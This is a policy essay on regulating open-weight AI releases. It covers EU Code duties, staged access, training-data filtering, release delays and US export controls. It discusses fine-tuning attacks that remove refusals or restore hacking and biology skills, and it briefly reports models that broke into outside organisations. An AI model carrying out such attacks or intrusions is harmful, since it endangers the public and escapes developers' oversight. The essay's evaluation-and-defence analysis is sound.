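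Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the developer qualifies for the lighter route or can't find anyone suitable after a proper search. Their evaluations must meet the same standards as the internal team's. METR's review of OpenAI's method for gpt-oss would not have been enough to meet this requirement by itself, but SecureBio's biology tests come closer. A developer that finds no suitable evaluator can proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

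For open-weight models, the main weakness of these requirements is the deadline. Measure 7.7 requires the developer to provide the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may first see the 48% on the day the weights go online. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer supplies an interim report, which must give its reasons for proceeding but need not include the full test results. An official who finds a serious error three weeks after launch can still get it fixed if the model is closed, but if the weights are open, the official can mostly only make sure that the developer avoids the error in future releases.

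A developer that tests a model and decides not to release it doesn't have to file a Model Report, because the requirement applies only to models placed on the market. The Commission may know from the notification that the model exists, but it won't necessarily learn that the developer withheld it because of a fine-tuning result.

After launch, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. A serious incident with a similar model or a better testing method could be enough. The developer must also update the report for each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed or the developer is about to release a stronger model.

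The public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires the developer to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive details. The summary has to describe the results and the safeguards at a high level. The developer might therefore publish only "Below our biology tier after adversarial testing" and leave out the 48%, the 60% and the gap between them.

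### How much of this mentions fine-tuning?

No measure in the Code explicitly calls for developers to fine-tune a model maliciously before publishing its weights. The table separates what the Code states from what readers must infer.

| Duty | In the text? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Make safeguards robust enough against fine-tuning attacks | Yes, as an example of an attack | Measure 5.1 |
| Test safeguards against such attacks | Yes, as an example | Appendix 3.3 |
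| Fine-tune to draw out capabilities | In part, as one of several suggested techniques | Appendix 3.2 |
| Assess versions with few or no safeguards | Yes, without mention of fine-tuning | Glossary entry for "model", Appendix 3.4 |
| Train in the dangerous field before an open release | Inferred | Appendix 3.2, because misusers could do so |
| Assume an attacker with a particular budget | No | The developer's own scenarios under Measure 2.2 |
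| Check copies that other people fine-tune after release | Inferred | Measures 3.5 and 7.6 |

The inference about specialist training is strong because, to avoid the test, a developer would have to argue that nobody in its scenarios has the skill, money or data for it. That is hard to believe for a model that millions of people can download.

It is much less clear how much effort developers must put into fine-tuning tests. For weight theft, Samwald and colleagues define one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but they give no equivalent for fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but another signatory could assume a hobbyist with a rented graphics card and report a score several points lower. The AI Office could remove most of this uncertainty by specifying which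 attacker developers should imitate when they plan an open release.

DeepSeek's withdrawn policy described testing a model with its service-layer guardrails off but its refusals intact. That test would probably not meet the Code's requirements, because the Code's definition of a model includes the most advanced versions with limited or no safeguards, and a model that still refuses requests is not one of those versions.

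### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can avoid some of the work for a model by comparing it with a stronger one that has already been through the process. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the strongest, is safe, it can rely on that work for the other two as long as it applies similar safeguards.

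The model used for comparison must be a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also have enough information about the model, and there must be no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model. The developer must not foresee any way for it to cause harm that differs materially from those of the reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no known differences, for instance in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

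The developer must show separately for each risk that its model is similarly safe or safer, so a model might qualify for hacking but not for biology. Where the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators or give independent researchers special access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either. The developer may also skip the public summary for a similarly safe or safer model, but must still explain the comparison in its Model Report.

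If the reference model is the developer's own closed model, an open-weight model with identical scores would probably not qualify as similarly safe, because its users can remove the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues list both the release strategy and the ease of removing guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 therefore wouldn't have shown that releasing gpt-oss was as safe as selling access to o3.

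An open-weight reference avoids this mismatch. If the reference is the developer's own earlier release, this route may save a lot of time. A rival's model is harder to use. Under the Code, a developer counts as having enough information about the reference if it could carry out the full assessment of that model itself, which takes more than downloading the weights. If the rival's model came out after July 2025, the rival must also have filed a Model Report. DeepSeek's R1-0528 is exempt from this requirement because it came out in May 2025, but a later model from a company that never filed a report can't serve as the reference, even if it has been widely downloaded.

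These conditions seem to prevent much of the upward creep in risk that purely marginal tests allow. A model that took the lighter route has skipped parts of the full assessment, so on a natural reading it can't become the reference for the next one. The developer has to keep comparing its models with one that went through the full assessment or one from before July 2025.

However, light-weight benchmarks can miss how a model responds to fine-tuning. Two models might both score 40% with their refusals removed, but specialist training might raise one to 42% and the other to 55%. The rule about known differences covers this gap only if the developer has tested for it. For an open release, it would be sensible to fine-tune both models briefly before claiming that they are equally safe.

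If a model later loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time if the weights of the developer's own model are already public.

### Security and monitoring after publication

Commitment 6 requires developers to protect model weights with measures such as encryption, limits on staff access and a register of every copy. These duties end when the weights become available for download, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model.

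But the developer may still have a more dangerous version on its servers, the unpublished copy that scored 48%. The Code treats fine-tuned copies as versions of a model, so the best reading is that the developer must keep protecting that copy until it is deleted. A thief who took it would not need the money or expertise that went into the fine-tuning.

The developer's other duties still apply in full, including the duty under Commitment 9 to report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, but if the weights are open, it might learn this very late or never.

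Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor their open-weight models even though they have no logs from other people's machines. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; offering rewards for finding flaws; and setting up channels for anonymous reports. A developer that also hosts the model must monitor the hosted version, which gives at least a sample of how people use the model.

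For the invented model, a developer could check Hugging Face every month for the most popular altered copies and give them the same 600 questions. If one scored 57%, above the 54% in the Model Report, the developer would have to update the report. The developer could not find copies that were kept private, and the people of most concern are probably the least likely to upload theirs.

Measure 3.5 also requires the developer to give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights gives them access to the model, but the developer would have to arrange separate access to a refusal-removed variant if it has one. The developer can't delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

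### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order measures to reduce risk and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million risks a fine of at most €15 million. The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market, though for open weights this would remove only the official download.

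Sorainen (2026), another law firm, reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules for these proceedings on 20 July 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has postponed other parts of the Act. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk AI systems. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

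The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Microsoft as signatories, all of which have published model weights. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, so most developers of the strongest open-weight models are outside the Code. They are still subject to the AI Act wherever it applies to their models. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own practices with the Code, and warns that they may get more requests for information.

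Outsiders cannot easily tell how signatories have documented their open-weight releases, because signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform, EU SEND. The Code sets no standard format for the public summaries, so a company could reasonably use a model card as one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, and that the Commission hasn't published the full list. The list may well include open-weight developers.

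The requests that have drawn the most attention concern closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned the two companies about models that broke into outside organisations during the summer, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One reason, according to Huxiu, is that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run.

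None of these accounts describes an order to delay, change or recall an open-weight model. The AI Office may be too small to issue many such orders soon. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the responsible unit has 36 staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

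### Should developers set their own limits?

One criticism of the Code is that the developer decides what counts as acceptable. It chooses the tiers, the tests, the assumed attacker and the safety margin, then judges whether its own model passes. If the company in the example had set its next tier at 75% instead of 60%, a fine-tuned score of 58% would have passed comfortably. METR (2025) has published a template for a safety framework based on the Code, with example language and sections for developers to complete, but two companies could fill it in quite differently and both appear to have followed the Code.

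Defenders can reply that nobody yet knows the right number, and that a limit officials set in 2025 might already be useless or far too strict. The Code also requires developers to justify their criteria, and many of their methods must be at least state of the art. If OpenAI and Google both treat 60% as dangerous, a company that chooses 75% will need a good explanation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. Signing the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can still find a signatory's limits too lax.

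The reply is fairly convincing for closed models, because the AI Office can read the justification after launch, object to it and have the developer add safeguards. For open weights, an objection is useful only if it comes before the upload. The AI Office should already have the developer's tiers by then, and its guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, so it could challenge a 75% threshold months ahead. But the AI Office isn't required to do so, and the developer doesn't have to share the fine-tuning result until launch day. Requiring the Model Report 20 business days before an open-weight release would delay the release by a month at most and let officials object before the upload.

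## What can a developer do between full release and refusal?

A developer with a worrying fine-tuning result can widen access to the model gradually, change the model, or delay its release. Developers have done all three, though usually because of a general concern about misuse rather than a fine-tuning score.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write fluent paragraphs, which was new, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

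In the meantime, OpenAI gave several research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. One was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which in effect ran a small worst-case fine-tuning test. Its researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found that they could produce new propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors often missed this text, but caught enough to give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

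The propaganda finding doesn't seem to have changed the later stages of the release. OpenAI reported it in the same announcement that released the full model, and said a different partner's result had made it more inclined to release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Since the 774-million version was already public, releasing the full model would add only about 0.2 points. Judged by what the full model would add, the propaganda result couldn't matter much, because people could presumably fine-tune the published versions in the same way.

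By then, withholding the full model also did less to limit access to models like it. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica in August, and others released larger models that autumn. OpenAI said it kept to its plan partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The plan had one serious weakness: no stage could be undone. If the 355-million-parameter version had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could have withheld the next one but couldn't have recalled the weights already published. A developer that starts by offering a single model on its own servers can still withdraw it.

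### Widening access to one model

Thinking Machines proposed stages of this kind in 2026, when it explained how it decided to publish the weights of its Inkling models. The table lists these stages, but its columns on evidence and control go somewhat beyond the company's brief descriptions.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What control it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Service access for selected users, such as defenders | Which software flaws the model finds, and how fast their owners fix them | It chooses the users, filters and logs requests, and can end access |
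| Monitored access for everyone | What misuse people attempt, and how often it gets past the filters | Filters, logs and bans |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How far outsiders can raise the model's dangerous abilities | It holds the weights, monitors use and can revoke access |
| Access to the model's internals for vetted researchers | How safeguards fail, and the most the model can do | Vetting and contracts, plus technical control if the work stays on its machines |
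| Open weights | Whatever people choose to reveal about their copies | None over downloaded copies |

A developer can give defenders access first so that they can repair software before attackers get the model. Thinking Machines compares this to security researchers privately warning a software company about a flaw before publishing it, and cites Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview as an example.

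Monitored general access is supposed to reveal misuse that might grow once the controls are removed. Many requests for help with attacks would be an important warning, but a low number is weaker evidence that release is safe, because people planning a serious attack may avoid services that keep logs and wait for the weights to be released.

A developer can probably learn the most about whether to publish a model's weights by offering hosted fine-tuning, in which customers supply their own data and control the training but the weights never leave the provider. Thinking Machines sells this service as Tinker, so the company has a commercial interest in recommending it. It acknowledges that someone misusing a model can do more this way than by only sending it requests, though less than with the weights. Defenders also benefit from fine-tuning. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge,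 a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

This stage also lets a developer check its allowance for missed elicitation. The invented biology model scored 48%, and the 6-point allowance put its worst case at 54%. Suppose that hundreds of customers fine-tune the model and the developer gives the most promising copies the same test. If the best copy scores 50%, the allowance looks ample. If it scores 57%, 3 points above the estimated worst case, the developer needs a larger allowance before it considers open weights. Most customers have no interest in biological weapons, so the developer should also pay some specialists to try to raise the score.

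Vetted researchers may need to examine or alter the model's internals. Thinking Machines notes that outsiders discovered how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. One group found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer. But if researchers keep copies on their own machines, a single leak has the same effect as publishing the weights.

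### When to move to the next stage

Thinking Machines says that at each step it will choose the most open option the evidence supports, and that a model won't automatically progress to open weights. A model the company holds back today might become safe to publish later as defences improve.

The company has not said what evidence would be enough to justify moving to the next stage. The post lists this as an open question, along with how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should pause progress, and how to measure whether the outside world is ready. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions.

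A usable rule could be short. To take invented numbers, a developer might commit to opening the weights only after three months in which no fine-tuned copy scored above 54%, and after software owners had fixed 90% of the serious flaws that defenders reported. Outsiders could then debate the figures and check whether the developer had kept to them. Without criteria, commercial pressure is likely to determine how fast the stages proceed, especially since Thinking Machines also wants them to move quickly so that what defenders learn isn't out of date.

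Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a staged release can reach open weights. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In mid-August 2026, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. By 24 September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed it among the most capable open-weight models, so the restricted stage probably lasted about six weeks at most. Neither source reports what the partners found or whether their findings affected the timing.

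### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking data

A developer can also make the model itself less dangerous. It can filter the training data, leave out certain practice tasks, or train the finished model to lose an ability. If the need for filtering becomes clear only after training, the developer has to train the model again from the start, which is expensive. Changing the later stages of training costs much less.

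Moonshot made later changes of this kind to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes the model as a version of the open-weight Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the late phase in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. As Moonshot scaled up this phase, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data from a middle phase and to security tasks among those the model practised on. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

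Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test. The model had to develop working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. It got three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
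|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the removal took away only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a much better hacking tool than K3.

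Moonshot defends its release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Among the open-weight models in the table, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from 4.8 points ahead of DeepSeek's model to 4.7 points behind it. A developer that refused to advance the open-weight frontier at all would have accepted only the filtered version.

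Both might have failed a test with a fixed limit on hacking ability, since a model that can exploit four out of five recent flaws in real software is dangerous by most standards. Moonshot's principle has no such limit, so the hacking ability it permits will rise whenever another company releases a stronger model.

Even so, it is unusual for a developer to measure a dangerous ability, change the model because of it, and publish the scores with and without the change, as Moonshot did. Moonshot tested what the model could do as trained, but not what someone misusing it could train it to do.

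Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API on 23 October and said the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Moonshot could therefore watch how people used the model for nearly two weeks before it gave up control. But it had promised a date before it saw any of that use, so delaying or withholding the weights in response would have meant breaking its promise.

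### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent also limited what its Hy4 model, launched on 4 November, learned about hacking. It filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, but kept security content it considered defensive, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting, says the defensive tasks included finding vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. Tencent's own testers found no sign that Hy4 posed a heightened hacking risk or could greatly simplify harmful biological experiments.

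A model that is good at finding security flaws for defenders is also good at finding them for intruders, who must then carry out the rest of the attack themselves or with another model. Moonshot's comparison gives some idea of how much its removal reduced the model's ability. The press reports on Hy4 include no score for an unfiltered version, so they don't show the effect of Tencent's filter.

Tencent (2026) had already published an open-weight preview of Hy4, also with 770 billion parameters, on 28 August. *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Tencent then substantially increased both the initial training and the post-training. If the preview's training data was less strictly filtered, a misuser could start from that model instead. The filter on Hy4 would then protect only against any hacking ability that the additional training would otherwise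 have added.

Tencent released the weights of Hy4 on 20 November, 16 days after the hosted launch, under a licence that permits modification and commercial use. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that a safety evaluation card and fine-tuning resources came with them. Tencent released the weights of the smaller Hy4 flash on 18 November, only two days after its hosted launch, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

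Alibaba has announced that it too will weaken the hacking abilities of its advanced models. The announcement, as reported, covers those models in general, so it can't be matched to a particular release date. To judge the measure, outsiders would need scores with and without the change, like those Moonshot provided.

### Can a misuser put the ability back?

A model that has been filtered to remove a dangerous ability needs a new worst-case fine-tuning test. The old result no longer applies, and the filtered model's score before fine-tuning can make the filtering look more effective than it is. Fine-tuning may raise that score much more than it raised the original model's, because the filtered model has more left to learn.

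Moonshot's figures show how much can depend on this. If a misuser's fine-tuning restored half of the 9.5 points that the removal cost, K3.1 Pro would draw level with DeepSeek's model on the exploit test. If it restored all of them, K3.1 Pro would be 4.8 points ahead, which is the position the unfiltered version was in. (DeepSeek's model might improve with fine-tuning as well, so a fair comparison would train both.)

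It is hard to guess how much a misuser could restore. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, the model's score barely changed, but Moonshot's much larger training run took K3 from 33.3% to 90.5%. A well-funded misuser could do more training than OpenAI did in that experiment, but far less than Moonshot did.

A model's size can offer some protection by making it harder to fine-tune. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and fine-tuning usually needs more memory than that. Most hobbyists don't have access to that much hardware, but the well-funded adversary OpenAI imagined would.

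Neither Moonshot nor Tencent appears to have published a worst-case fine-tuning test. Maier's account of Moonshot's cybersecurity section describes a comparison with an unfiltered version but mentions no attempt to train the skill back in. Reports on Hy4 mention Tencent's safety tests and evaluation card, but no malicious fine-tuning.

### How well does data filtering hold up?

The best evidence that the effects of filtering training data can survive fine-tuning comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), AISI's biology study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on the full data and others on data without the documents most relevant to biological threats.

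The filter first checked every document against a list of biology terms. More than 90% of documents contained few or none of these terms and passed. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then read many of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 9.5% of all documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

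The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on fill-in questions about biology relevant to weapons. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, and did so for far longer than models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

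These are strong results, but the attack used little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 300 million tokens on a model of this size need about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

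The researchers think a misuser's main difficulty would be finding good training data. The 24,453 documents they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and those documents were only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Data of similar quality might cost a misuser tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. This would stop many people, but that sum is a small part of the budget OpenAI assumed.

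Filtering also does little when someone misusing the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract at hand, and the filtered models did well once they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. A realistic test of a filtered model therefore has to combine fine-tuning with access to outside text, especially since web search accounted for much of the gain in OpenAI's biology tests.

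Results from much larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and found no clear difference in ability. Perhaps it removed too little, since a fact that appears in many documents will still be in the data if half of them remain. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Thinking Machines raises another possibility, that larger models can work out what the filter removed. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment.

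Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, but much less well for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text, for example, weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. Thinking Machines likewise thinks filtering is promising in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and its model still solved 81% of the exploit tasks after the removal.

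Moonshot also removed the material late. Its new model builds on K3, so the removal couldn't affect what K3 had already learned in its initial training. *Deep Ignorance* excluded the material from the beginning, so its results give little reason to expect a change made near the end to be as durable.

### How much does waiting help?

A developer that can't remove an ability from a model can delay making it available to everyone. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and postponing a release gives defenders more time to prepare.

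Recent delays have been short compared with AISI's estimated lag. Moonshot released its weights nearly two weeks after its hosted launch, a delay of about 6% to 10% of that lag. Tencent's 16-day delay was 8% to 13% of it. Six weeks, the likely maximum for GLM-5.3, would be a fifth to a third. To restore the six-to-ten-month lag of 2025, every leading open-weight developer would have to wait another two or three months.

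On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight model was already ahead of the filtered K3.1 Pro, so delaying K3.1 Pro longer would have denied attackers very little. Delaying the unfiltered version would have been more useful, because it was ahead of DeepSeek's model. But a company also loses the most by delaying a model that is ahead, since it gives up a lead that may last only weeks.

The benefit also depends on what defenders do with the time. If security teams have no strong closed model to use, the developer can give them early access to the model it is holding back, as Z.ai did with its partners. Software owners then have to write fixes and persuade users to install them, which can take longer than finding the flaws.

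AISI's estimate compares models as their developers released them, and someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking might close part of the gap. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that such fine-tuning could make little difference, but this evidence comes from one model in 2025.

The estimate also applies only to hacking. A few months' delay would help less against biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines are slower to build. Filtering looks more promising there, at least when the developer does it from the beginning. Moonshot and Tencent mainly publicised filters against hacking, where the evidence for filtering is weaker and a longer delay might have done more.

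A delay can also give a developer time to test a changed model properly. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Moonshot had promised its weights within 8 business days of the hosted launch, and Tencent published Hy4's weights 12 business days after its own. Either company could have started fine-tuning tests before launch, but if it started them at launch, it had about half the recommended time.

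## What can governments do before and after weights are published?

Moonshot and Tencent decided for themselves how long to wait before publishing their weights. Outside the EU, governments have few powers designed to take that decision away from developers. The United States, China and the United Kingdom don't appear to require a worst-case fine-tuning test before an open release. A bad test result can still matter if it gives officials a reason to use a more general power, or if the developer has publicly promised to act on it.

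### Voluntary access in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days is about 21 business days, and the EU Code suggests at least 20 for most evaluations, so a serious fine-tuning test would just fit. But the testers would need the weights, or at least a hosted fine-tuning service, from the first day.

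The US government's AI risk review leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. They were responding to hints from officials that the government would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese developers allegedly copying American closed models by training on their outputs. The article argues that the campaign's effect went beyond its aim.

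Excluding open-weight models from government reviews makes little sense on safety grounds. Test results for open weights are useful mainly before release, so a government that can review only a few models should probably start with the open ones.

The order itself attaches no consequence to a bad fine-tuning result, because developers don't have to submit their models. Officials may still pressure a developer informally, but outsiders would struggle to find out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was still withholding the framework's details.

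### Could export controls stop an upload?

Export controls give the US government a stronger power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that this included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

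An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Such a notice lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company, without a general rule or any public warning. The department has to cite a risk of dangerous use but doesn't need a particular test score. It could easily send a letter because of a bad fine-tuning result, or because of much weaker evidence.

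It is unclear whether a similar letter could stop an open release. Lawyers disagree about whether providers of hosted models export anything. The weights never leave the provider's servers, so the Harvard Law Review essay raises the question of whether answering a prompt from someone abroad counts as an export. Publishing the weights removes that doubt, because people abroad receive the model itself. But US export controls don't cover "published" technology, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so they generally don't apply to open weights that are already online.

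The case is harder when an American developer has finished a model but not yet uploaded it. The government could argue that the weights are still unpublished, so a letter can require a licence for the upload. The developer could reply that the exclusion exists to let people publish without permission, and that it would do little to protect that freedom if officials could step in just before each publication. No court appears to have settled this for model weights. A letter would probably stop the upload, since few companies would risk the penalties to test the question in court.

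The department could also change the rule. Its regulations already cover ready-to-print files for 3D-printed guns even after someone posts them online. In January 2025 it considered a similar exception for model weights and decided against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay that calls the framework largely symbolic, quotes the bureau's reasoning that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" suggests the bureau believed it could decide differently later.

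The exemption also weakened the controls on closed models. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the rule didn't cover any model trained with less computing power than the most advanced open-weight model. Each larger open release would have raised that threshold, much as it raises the reference score in a marginal test.

The rule also exempted further-trained copies unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly two million times less than the lower figure. The rule would therefore not have covered a copy that someone fine-tuned for biological weapons and sold privately abroad. Chris McGuire said on the podcast ChinaTalk that the Trump administration isn't enforcing these controls.

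Any American licensing rule for weights would probably also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. American courts generally expect a licensing scheme for speech to have clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. A public rule based on fine-tuning results could meet those conditions more easily than a secret letter.

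### From monitoring to disclosure

In 2024 the federal government planned to monitor open weights without restricting them. NTIA's report that year recommended that officials collect and evaluate evidence of the risks, and restrict access only if the evidence justified it. A fine-tuning test that revealed serious risks would have been the kind of evidence the report asked officials to collect.

NTIA wrote that report under a Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the order had also set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. CAISI still does part of the monitoring, such as its assessment of GLM-5.2, but the government hasn't said what result would lead it to restrict a model.

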